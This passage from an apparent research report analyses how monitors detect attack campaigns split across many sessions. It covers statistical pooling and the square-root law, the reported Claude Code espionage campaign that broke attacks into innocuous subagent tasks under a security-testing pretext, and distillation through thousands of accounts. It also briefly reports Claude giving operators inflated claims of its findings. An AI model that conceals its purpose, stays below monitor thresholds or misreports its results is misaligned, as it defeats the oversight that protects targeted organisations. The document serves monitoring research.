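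Over the eight years, the detector marked 99 periods of apparent distributed attack, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real ones, the machines targeted a common set of servers, and in 25 they all tried the user name "root", the standard administrator account. Javed and Paxson grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines. They wrongly classed only 37 harmless machines as attackers. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory had apparently missed one of them.

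Nobody knows how many attacks the method missed, because there was no independent list of attacks to check its results against. Each attacking machine made only about two attempts an hour on any one server, but many of them tried dozens of servers. A detector that counted each machine's failures across the whole site could therefore have caught most of the 35 campaigns without this method.

Three campaigns were spread too thinly for that. In one, 88 machines spent three days trying six user names, all of which existed at the laboratory. This attack appeared at none of the comparison sites, so it was probably aimed at Berkeley. Another used 1,734 machines, and its timing closely matched that of Hansteen's largest wave. Of the 35 campaigns, 16 also appeared in the records of at least one comparison site.

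### Password spraying in 2026

Attackers now often use password spraying, which Microsoft describes as pairing a large list of user names with a few common passwords. Many services lock an account after several wrong passwords, but in spraying, attackers make only a few guesses at each account. If the guesses also come from many addresses, the counts per account and per address both stay low. The US cybersecurity agency and its partners warned that Iranian attackers had used password spraying and other forms of guessing against healthcare and other critical organisations since October 2023 (CISA, 2024).

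These attacks have grown much larger since Hansteen's time. The Hacker News' *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (2026) reports figures from the security company Huntress for a campaign against Microsoft's cloud logins. Between 12 and 26 June 2026, the attacker made more than 81 million login attempts and got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations. That is about one account per million attempts, which is worthwhile only because each attempt takes almost no resources. All the traffic came from one provider's block of 2⁹⁶ internet addresses. Counting attempts separately for each address would be hopeless, but a single count for the block would show the whole campaign.

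The July activity was harder to group. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* (2026) describes about 1.5 million attempts a day from roughly 12,800 addresses, with each address making about 900 attempts in total. If all the addresses were equally active, each made about five attempts an hour, well below the threshold of 20 that Javed and Paxson used to remove the easy cases.

Failed logins don't reveal an attacker who already has a working credential. Javed and Paxson excluded stolen credentials from their study because a login that succeeds on the first try looks like any other. Rojas (2026), in *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*, reported 2,900 login attempts a minute over four days in October. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) instead describes the same incident as abuse of application credentials by a group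 that used an AI agent framework.

### Detection in network hardware

Keeping evidence about every source is hard on a fast network. A programmable switch can forward more than a trillion bits a second but may have only a few megabytes of memory for such records. In *immUNITY*, Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) examined 15 minutes of traffic from a Japanese internet backbone and found that scans made up 71% of connections but only 17% of packets. Their system lets the switch forward clearly harmless connections directly, and a network card with its own processor and much more memory examines the rest.

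On another set of real traffic, the system found 99% of the scanning addresses and wrongly marked 0.06% of the harmless ones. It still decides by counting failed connections, with a suggested threshold of 25 from one source in 15 minutes. The test labels came from Zeek, the current version of Bro, whose rules the system had adapted, so the 99% shows that hardware can do the work of an existing detector at very high speed. The test didn't measure how many slower scans both would miss.

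*SweepSketch* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect attacks that flood a whole block of addresses while sending only a few packets to each. The attackers often forge source addresses, so records about sources are of little use, and methods that relied on them scored at most 0.049 on a scale where 1 is perfect. SweepSketch instead keeps a running score for each destination block. The score rises by 38 when a packet signals a newly contacted address in the block and falls by 26 otherwise, but never drops below zero. These steps are scaled logarithms of likelihood ratios like those in the Threshold Random Walk, so the design combines that method's evidence with CUSUM's running score.

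In tests with half-second attacks, SweepSketch raised the alarm before the attack ended in 95.6% of cases. It is much less suited to long attacks. To avoid flagging blocks that are always busy, it also compares the number of new destinations with the block's own recent average. As a gradual attack continues, it raises this average, and after about 22 to 30 seconds it no longer looks unusual. Any threshold that adapts to recent activity has some version of this problem. Javed and Paxson avoided it by fixing their normal mean in advance, at the risk that honest behaviour would change over the years.

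### What carries over to AI agents

Some of these methods could transfer to AI services almost unchanged. A provider could keep a likelihood ratio for each customer that changes only with new evidence, so a customer could not erase it by waiting. The ratio would have to carry over between sessions. A provider could also follow Javed and Paxson in looking first for a change in the total, then for the accounts behind it. That leaves far fewer accounts to link, and the provider can save slower, more resource-intensive checks for after an alarm.

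An equivalent of the failed login is much harder to find for AI agents. A server records every failed login automatically, and honest users at Berkeley failed only about 7% of the time, while a password guesser almost always fails. Most requests to an AI agent carry no similar sign of bad intent. A request to find weaknesses in a program can come from its developer or from a thief, and the agent may complete the task equally well for both.

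Refusals and warnings from automated classifiers are the nearest substitute, but they are weaker evidence. If a classifier flags 5% of harmless requests and 10% of requests in a harmful campaign, the calculation that gave 5.4 attempts for a port scanner gives about 218 requests at the same error rates. A campaign that needs only 50 requests would usually be over before the test reached a decision.

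Small campaigns are also harder to detect in a busy service. Hansteen had an advantage because his server happened to have little legitimate traffic. At Berkeley, fifty extra failures a day stood out among 500 logins because they added about 10 per 100. In a service with a million requests a day, fifty extra warnings would add only 0.005 per 100. The provider would have to count within much narrower categories, such as requests about one type of industrial equipment, where harmless use is rare enough for a small campaign to stand out.

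Berkeley was also the target of the attacks it studied, so every guess against its servers reached a machine it controlled. An AI provider sees only the requests sent to its own models, and the rest of a campaign may run on a competitor's model or on the attacker's own computers. The rules for clearing honest users also work poorly for an AI provider. A past login proves that someone knows the password, but a year of harmless requests does not show that the next one is harmless. Shared targets are weaker evidence too, because thousands of unrelated developers may ask agents to work on the same popular software on the same day.

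## How much does pooling evidence across sessions help?

Signs of misuse in a single agent session are usually weak, but a monitor can add them up over many sessions. Suppose a monitor gives every session a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless sessions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sessions in a harmful campaign score 0.2 higher on average, and all scores are independent. This difference is so small that a random campaign session would score higher than a random harmless one only about 56% of the time.

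An alarm set at 3 standard deviations (3 sigma) flags 0.135% of harmless sessions and 0.26% of campaign sessions. In a campaign of 400 sessions, the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is about 64%. For 400 harmless sessions, the chance is about 42%, so a single alarm is poor evidence of a campaign.

Adding up the 400 scores works much better. The variances of independent scores add, so the sum for a harmless group has a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The campaign raises the sum by 400 × 0.2 = 80, or 4 standard deviations. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations, or a sum of 60, catches about 84% of campaigns and flags only 0.135% of harmless groups. The alarm on single sessions would need a threshold of about 4.5 standard deviations to flag as few harmless groups, and it would then catch only 0.34% of campaigns.

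For *n* sessions, the shift grows in proportion to *n* and the noise in proportion to √*n*, so the pooled shift is 0.2√*n* sigma:

| Sessions pooled | Pooled shift | Campaigns caught at 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 sigma | 0.26% |
| 25 | 1 sigma | 2.3% |
| 100 | 2 sigma | 16% |
| 225 | 3 sigma | 50% |
| 400 | 4 sigma | 84% |
| 900 | 6 sigma | 99.9% |

Pooling does little for short campaigns. One that finishes its work in 25 sessions would almost always escape this alarm.

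### Campaigns mixed into unlinked traffic

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence across millions of users, but any such monitor has to work out which sessions belong together. Suppose the 400 campaign sessions are among 40,000 that the provider cannot link, so it must sum all of them. The campaign still raises the sum by 80, but the standard deviation is now √40,000 = 200. The shift falls to 0.4 standard deviations, and the alarm catches only 0.47% of campaigns, compared with a false positive rate of 0.135%.

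In general, if a pool of *N* sessions contains *k* campaign sessions and each has a shift of *d*, then

pooled shift = *dk*/√*N*

A better score would not make up for the missing links. Doubling *d* to 0.4 gives a pooled shift of 0.8 sigma, and the alarm then catches 1.4% of campaigns. Catching 84% again would require a score ten times as sensitive as the original, or the original score with the right 400 sessions linked.

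The links don't have to be perfect. Suppose the provider finds only half the campaign and pools 200 sessions, or finds the whole campaign but also includes 400 unrelated sessions. In both cases the shift is 2.8 sigma, and the alarm catches about 43% of campaigns.

A more sophisticated test of the unlinked traffic would not help much either. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reviews the problem of detecting a few raised scores among many ordinary ones. Below a certain boundary, no test can do better than chance when the number of scores is large, not even the likelihood ratio test, which is the best possible when both distributions are known. In the example with 40,000 sessions, the likelihood ratio test would have an effective shift of about 0.404 sigma, compared with 0.4 for the simple sum. Other tests can do much better than a sum when the campaign sessions are rare but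 have very high scores.

### The square-root law

The same calculation shows how much a campaign could do without being noticed. Suppose the harm a session does is proportional to the shift in its score, and let *H* be the total of these shifts over *n* linked sessions. The pooled shift is then *H*/√*n* sigma. At 1 sigma the alarm catches only 2.3% of campaigns, so a campaign can usually go unnoticed as long as *H* is no more than √*n*. Under a separate limit of 0.2 on each session, by contrast, *H* can reach 0.2*n*:

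| Linked sessions | Total possible under separate limits | Total that shifts the pooled score by 1 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 20 |
| 40,000 | 8,000 | 200 |
| 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 2,000 |

With 100 times as many sessions, the total allowed by separate limits grows 100-fold, but the total that can escape the pooled alarm grows only tenfold, a relationship called the square-root law. The pooled alarm is still weaker than a cap on the total, which doesn't grow with the number of sessions, because harmless sessions add noise to the pooled score. A detector with a fixed margin, such as Javed and Paxson's CUSUM, does not achieve square-root growth, because an excess below the margin never builds up.

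The square root law comes from research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considered a suspect whose computer holds many pictures, some or all of which may contain parts of a hidden message. Investigators have a detector that estimates how much of each picture's capacity is in use, but it is too unreliable to trust on any single picture. Ker analysed three ways to combine the results: counting the positive ones, averaging them, and applying a form of likelihood ratio test. Under all three, if the detector's errors are not too extreme, the amount someone can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of pictures.

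Ker then tested the methods on 14,000 photographs with tens of millions of simulated hiding attempts. Detection was still poor when hidden data filled 1% of the capacity of 10 photographs, 0.3% of 100, or 0.1% of 1,000. Those totals equal 0.1, 0.3 and 1 times the capacity of a single photograph. So a hundred times as many photographs held about ten times as much data at a similar difficulty of detection, as the law predicts.

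The three methods have different weaknesses. Counting positive results gives a very high score the same weight as a slightly positive one, so it does badly when the hidden data is concentrated in a few pictures. An average depends only on the total, regardless of how the data is distributed. In the agent example, counting the sessions that score above zero would catch a little over half of the campaigns, while summing the scores would catch 84%. A provider also has reason to keep an alarm on single sessions alongside the pooled one, since a few sessions in a campaign may be suspicious enough to trigger it on their own.

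Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved a similar law for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012). A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens and tries to tell whether there is anything besides noise. A transmission of power *P* raises the warden's average power reading by *P*. Over *n* readings, the random error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the sender has to reduce *P* at the same rate to stay undetected. At low power, the number of bits that get through is roughly proportional to *nP*, and therefore to √*n*.

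They also proved that, as *n* grows, a sender who tries to exceed this rate will either be detected almost certainly or send a message that the receiver cannot decode reliably. The warden in this proof only measures average power and does not need to know the sender's code.

Bash and colleagues explained that the two laws have the same form because of a property of relative entropy, which measures how much evidence an average observation gives for telling two distributions apart. For normal scores with a small shift δ, each session contributes δ²/2, so *n* independent sessions contribute *n*δ²/2. To keep this total constant, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. A campaign with half the shift per session therefore takes four times as many sessions to detect.

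### Drifting baselines

The calculations so far assume that the monitor knows how harmless sessions score, but for AI agents those scores change all the time. A new model may refuse more requests, a new classifier may score the same requests differently, and a customer may move from web design to security testing. If the average harmless score rises by 0.05 and the monitor doesn't adjust, the false positive rate for single sessions barely changes. But for a group of 400 harmless sessions, the pooled score shifts by 1 sigma, and the alarm flags 2.3% of such groups, 17 times as many as before. For groups of 10,000 sessions, the shift is 5 sigma, and the alarm flags 98% of harmless groups.

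Ker had this problem with photographs. The detector's average error was 0.00018 on the main collection but 0.005 or more on some other types of image. When there were many pictures, the larger error produced a lot of false positives in the pooled tests. Training the detector on the right type of image removed the problem, but investigators may not know where a suspect's pictures came from.

One remedy is to subtract the largest plausible drift from every score before adding the scores up. If that margin is 0.05, the monitor will miss a campaign whose sessions have shifts below 0.05, however many sessions it pools. The total that can go unnoticed then grows in proportion to *n* again, although at a quarter of the rate that separate limits of 0.2 would allow.

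Research on radio has reached the same conclusion. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) describes earlier work in which a warden's uncertainty about the noise level let the hidden message grow in proportion to *n*. It cautions that this work assumed the noise was always at the worst level for the warden, so a sender could not rely on the result in practice. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of the law but explicitly excludes cases where uncertainty about the noise level persists.

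Another remedy is to estimate the normal level from the traffic being examined. This has the same weakness as SweepSketch's recent average, and it fails when every session in a group belongs to the campaign. When only some do, the campaign can be detected only through small differences in the shape of the distribution. *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) found that detection is much harder when the harmless mean is unknown. If ε is the campaign's share of *n* sessions and *d* is its shift, reliable detection requires ε*d*√*n* to be large when the harmless mean is known, and ε*d*²√*n* to be large when it isn't. For the 400 campaign sessions among 40,000, these values are 0.4 and 0.08.

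A provider could get a better baseline from separate, similar traffic in the same period, for example by comparing a customer's security tests with other customers' tests on the same model. This can also reduce the noise. Ahmadi and colleagues showed that, in their radio model, the amount someone can hide is proportional to the variance that remains after the warden subtracts everything predictable. In the agent example, halving the standard deviation of the scores would double the pooled shift from 4 to 8 sigma.

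### Correlated and extreme scores

Agent sessions are also rarely independent. Sessions in one project share the same code, instructions and subject, so if one harmless session gets a high score, the others probably will too. When each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is

*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 400 sessions, a correlation of just 0.01 between sessions raises the standard deviation of the sum from 20 to about 45. If the alarm threshold stays at 60, the alarm flags 9% of harmless groups instead of 0.135%. The provider can restore the original false positive rate by raising the threshold to about 134, but the campaign shifts the sum by only 1.8 of the new standard deviations, so the alarm catches about 11% of campaigns.

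Adding more sessions helps only up to a point, because these correlated sessions never provide more evidence than 100 independent ones. As *n* grows, the pooled shift approaches 0.2/√0.01 = 2 sigma but never exceeds it, so the alarm cannot catch more than 16% of campaigns.

The limit can be worse if the provider does not know how strong the correlation is. In *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved that a detector of radio signals has a minimum signal strength below which it is unreliable when the correlation in the noise is uncertain. A provider should therefore set its threshold using the totals of whole groups of harmless sessions, since these already include the effect of correlation. Subtracting what the sessions in a project have in common would reduce the noise, but could also remove the evidence of a campaign that runs through the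 whole project.

Extreme scores also slow pooling down. The errors of Ker's detector had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very large errors were fairly common. With tails as heavy as those in the main collection, averaging *n* scores reduces the random error by a factor proportional to *n*^0.38 instead of *n*^0.5. Averaging 400 scores then reduces it only about tenfold instead of twentyfold. The likelihood ratio test largely avoids this problem because it gives extreme scores less weight. A provider could approximate this test by capping each session's score before adding them up, and use the alarm on single sessions to catch very high scores.

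### Campaigns that look like ordinary work

The square-root law also requires that harmful activity leave some statistical trace. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, studied the exception, where a mixture of transmitted symbols looks exactly like silence to the warden. The length of the hidden message can then grow in proportion to *n*. Such a mixture is more likely to exist when the sender has many symbols and the warden can distinguish only a few outcomes.

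If a monitor records only whether a classifier flagged each session, pooling the flags may reveal nothing, however many sessions the provider links. This can happen when some kinds of campaign session trigger the flag more often than ordinary work and others less often, so that the campaign's overall flag rate is normal. A more detailed record, such as the tools and targets involved, makes an exact match with ordinary work less likely, but it cannot help if the sessions really are the same as ordinary ones and do harm only in combination.

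The provider also usually doesn't know when a campaign began. It may have to test many possible periods, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result that when a sender secretly picks one of *T* time slots of length *n*, the amount that can stay hidden grows with √(*n* log *T*), up to a maximum proportional to *n*. Searching a few dozen periods therefore makes only a modest difference.

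*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warned against treating the square-root law as universal, because other reasonable models of steganography allow growth in proportion to *n*. The law is also hard to apply to agents because it counts bits, and the harm an agent does may have little to do with the amount of suspicious activity. For example, one successful password theft can matter more than 1,000 failed attempts.

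### Why most alarms can still be false

In the earlier table of 10,000 sessions, most alarms were false even though 1% of the sessions were harmful. Campaigns may be far rarer than that. Suppose a provider monitors a million groups of 400 sessions and ten of them are campaigns. The pooled alarm catches about eight campaigns and also flags about 1,350 harmless groups, so about one alarm in 160 is real. This is still much better than the alarm on single sessions, which would flag about 540,000 harmless sessions and only about ten from campaigns.

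Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to ignore how common harmful cases are when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions (two intrusions affecting ten records each). Even if a detector caught all 20, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real.

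The false positive rate therefore matters much more than recall here. Axelsson reviewed published results for a range of detectors, and several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Studies of power station and factory operators suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

A provider can raise the threshold, but this costs recall unless it can also pool more sessions. These are the results for a million groups and ten campaigns:

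| Threshold | False alarms | Campaigns caught, 400 sessions each | Campaigns caught, 900 sessions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1,350 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 4.26 sigma | 10 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 4.75 sigma | 1 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

With 900 linked sessions per group, the provider can have almost no false alarms and still catch most campaigns. With 400, it has to accept either more false alarms or more missed campaigns. The very low false alarm rates assume that scores follow a normal distribution far into the tail. Real scores may not, so the provider would need to check these rates against a large number of harmless groups.

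The provider could also keep the 3-sigma threshold and examine each flagged group more closely instead of suspending it. If this second check caught 90% of the campaigns among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless groups, about 14 false alarms and between seven and eight real ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but a company that tests its own networks for weaknesses could set off both for the same innocent reason.

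## What has splitting looked like against AI services?

Since November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies have described several campaigns that spread their work over many sessions or accounts. One was a series of break-ins, in which tasks that looked harmless combined into an attack. The others collected a model's answers to train a competing model, so their gain grew with the total number of answers. Nearly all the figures come from the companies whose models the campaigns used.

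### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

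The group had built software around Claude that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate subagents and combined the results across sessions. A subagent could do its part without seeing the attack's purpose, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Real security testers ask for many of the same tasks, so a monitor that judged one task at a time would have had little evidence of an attack.

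Anthropic wrote that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It did not explain what the detection system measured, or whether it combined evidence from several sessions. Anthropic must have connected sessions and accounts in the investigation that followed, because over ten days it mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and began developing new ways to investigate distributed attacks.

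The attack was slower than Anthropic first reported. In a shorter account published under the same title, Anthropic originally wrote that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The 16 agents in Carlini's compiler project would together make about three requests per second if each made one every five seconds. Several requests per second is therefore good evidence that software is sending them, but weak evidence that they are harmful.

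Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no internet addresses or other technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the attribution. Claude's reports to the operators were also unreliable evidence, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

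### Training competitors on Claude's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a small model on those of a larger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, in which a developer uses someone else's model without permission. A distiller usually needs a large number of answers to train on.

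In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a separate total for each company and describes the evidence for each attribution:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
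| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | data attached to requests, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | data attached to requests, matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | data attached to requests, infrastructure, and timing that matched public product plans |

The individual prompts could look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data, as many honest customers might. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

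The accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic responded by adding new detection tools, tightening checks on some types of account, and sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also began working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

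A larger allegation followed in June. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The operators targeted Claude's skills in software engineering and multi-step tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

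### Four prompts per user

OpenAI's case involved far fewer requests from each user. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the record a model makes as it works through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users because it could help others reproduce the model's abilities.

The first activity dated from early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern on 24 and 25 July, an average of four prompts per user over the two days. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the operation.

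No practical per-user limit would stop someone who sends two prompts a day. These prompts stood out because of what they asked for. The operators got the models to repeat protected reasoning in visible form, helped by a bug that exposed protected data from one conversation in another. OpenAI fixed the bug, banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August, which supports OpenAI's account of the flaw but not its claim about who was behind the campaign.

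OpenAI has since described removing whole networks of accounts at once. It bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese press report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Those totals do not show how many of the banned users were honest. If one exposed account can get every account linked to it banned, an innocent customer whose account is linked by mistake can lose access.

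### Why the averages look ordinary

Dividing each total by the number of accounts gives these averages:

| Campaign | Accounts or users | Exchanges or prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, Anthropic's February report | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, Anthropic's June letter | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July only | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

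The Alibaba allegation covers 45 days, so its average is about 26 exchanges a day. If an exchange is one request and its answer, a developer using a coding agent can exceed that number in a single task, because the agent usually sends a new request after each tool result. The February post gives no dates for the campaigns, so its average of 670 cannot be turned into a daily rate.

A rate limit on each account would have made no difference at these averages. Even if limited to one request a minute each, 25,000 accounts could send 36 million requests in a day, more than the alleged Alibaba campaign sent in 45 days. The campaign's accounts together made about 640,000 exchanges a day, a total that might well have looked unusual if it had appeared under one customer's name.

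The averages can also hide very uneven use. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even 1,000 accounts would mean 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average, and 200 accounts would mean 17,000 each. Either way, the remaining accounts would average about 550 to 570. A cap of 2,000 exchanges per account could therefore have severely restricted Moonshot's campaign without affecting most of MiniMax's traffic.

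Account turnover also affects the daily rate per account. Anthropic found that when it banned one account, another took its place, so the 25,000 accounts may not all have been active at once during the 45 days. If each lasted nine days, 5,000 would have been active on a typical day, and each would have made about 128 exchanges a day instead of 26. A provider measuring each account's daily use while it was active would see the higher number.

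### Resale relays

An account may also carry the traffic of many people. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and many users there reach it through relays. These servers pool AI accounts and issue their own keys to customers, so the provider sees only the relay. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). In one cluster, over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, about 13 per relay.

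The account is a poor unit for rate limits because several customers can share one account, and a relay can spread one customer's requests over several accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so an average for those accounts would include both.

Such mixing also weakens a pooled alarm. In the earlier example, 400 linked campaign sessions shifted the pooled score by 4 sigma. If the same accounts also carried 3,600 sessions from unrelated customers, the shift would fall to about 1.3 sigma, and an alarm set at 3 sigma would miss most such campaigns. To avoid this, the provider would have to separate the customers within the accounts as well as link the accounts correctly.

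Team Cymru could not read the prompts, so it could not confirm that anyone was using the relays for distillation. It found 17 relays that sent data straight to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded, which could be a sign of large-scale automated querying. But legitimate coding agents also upload much more than they download, because they often resend the same code and conversation with each request. Sumner's translation of Bun used more than eight times as many input tokens as output tokens, even excluding cached input.

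### The agencies' advisory

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are the four that Anthropic had already accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

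According to the agencies' advisory, the companies also split their work across several model developers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single one could detect the whole operation. Even a perfect count of Claude traffic would then cover only part of a campaign. The agencies therefore recommended that providers compare activity with one another. They also advised providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest.

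Another recommendation was to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. If a provider does this to a legitimate customer by mistake, the customer may never notice that the answers are slightly worse, whereas a customer who is wrongly refused knows that something went wrong and can complain.

In the advisory, three government agencies support Anthropic's accusations, but this independently confirms them only to the extent that the agencies had their own evidence. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It puts the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 but dates the distillation used for R1 and another model, V3, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Later updates to those models could explain this. But the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled in this period include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of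 September 2025.

### Replies and doubts about attribution

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

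OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI. Johnson noted that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. The 15,000 suspicious users were identified by a shared pattern of behaviour, so they may include several unconnected groups using the same trick.

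In February, Anthropic explained more of its reasoning, including the types of evidence it used, and disclosed that other companies had seen some of the same actors. It did not publish the evidence. Matching request data to a named researcher would be strong evidence if the data were genuine and hard to fake, but only someone with access to the logs can judge that.

### Breach of terms and harm

If accurate, the distillation reports mainly show that people broke the companies' rules. Anthropic itself listed breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) described its February accusation as one of violating corporate law. American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba allegation in June.

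Some of the same corporate groups could also buy AI services legally. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google were supplying subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore. OpenAI said it prohibited direct access from China but allowed some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from approved places. So a coding request that was allowed from a group's Singapore subsidiary could be forbidden if the group sent it from Beijing.

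A breach of the terms can also be harmless in itself. Someone in China who uses a relay to fix a bug in a school project breaks the same regional rule as a distiller. The espionage would have been harmful whatever Anthropic's terms said, because the attackers got into other organisations' systems and stole data.

The companies argue that distillation is a safety risk because a distilled model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic said distilled models are unlikely to keep those safeguards, which is a prediction about how competitors will behave. OpenAI tested part of the argument by training copies of one student model on different material. 新智元 reported that copies trained on a stronger model's full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on its summaries and final answers. This result supports keeping the full reasoning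 hidden, but it does not measure how much any accused company's model gained, which would be difficult to establish without that company's training records.

Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic, which supports export controls on advanced chips, cited the February campaigns as a further reason for those controls. These interests are not evidence that the figures are wrong, but outsiders don't have the logs to check them. They cannot tell whether the 24,000 accounts belonged to three campaigns, or how much of the traffic came from a relay's unrelated customers. They also cannot estimate what share of campaigns is detected, because the published cases include only those that someone caught.

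## How do monitors keep track of activity across sessions?

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it to judge the current one. Its designers have to decide what to store, how to find the earlier sessions that matter for a new request, and how much evidence justifies a review that is slower and takes more resources. The monitor also has to reach its verdict in time. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign after detecting it, whereas a monitor that connects sessions as requests arrive can block a request before the agent acts on it.

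### Grouping requests by content

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a paper by Brown and colleagues at two American universities, works on live traffic in this way. It groups requests by content and does not try to establish who owns the accounts. The idea is that the parts of an attack often resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. Each new request goes through five steps:

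1. A language model reads the session so far and gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the session's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, or group of similar requests, and adds the request to the nearest one. If no cluster is close enough, the request starts a new one.
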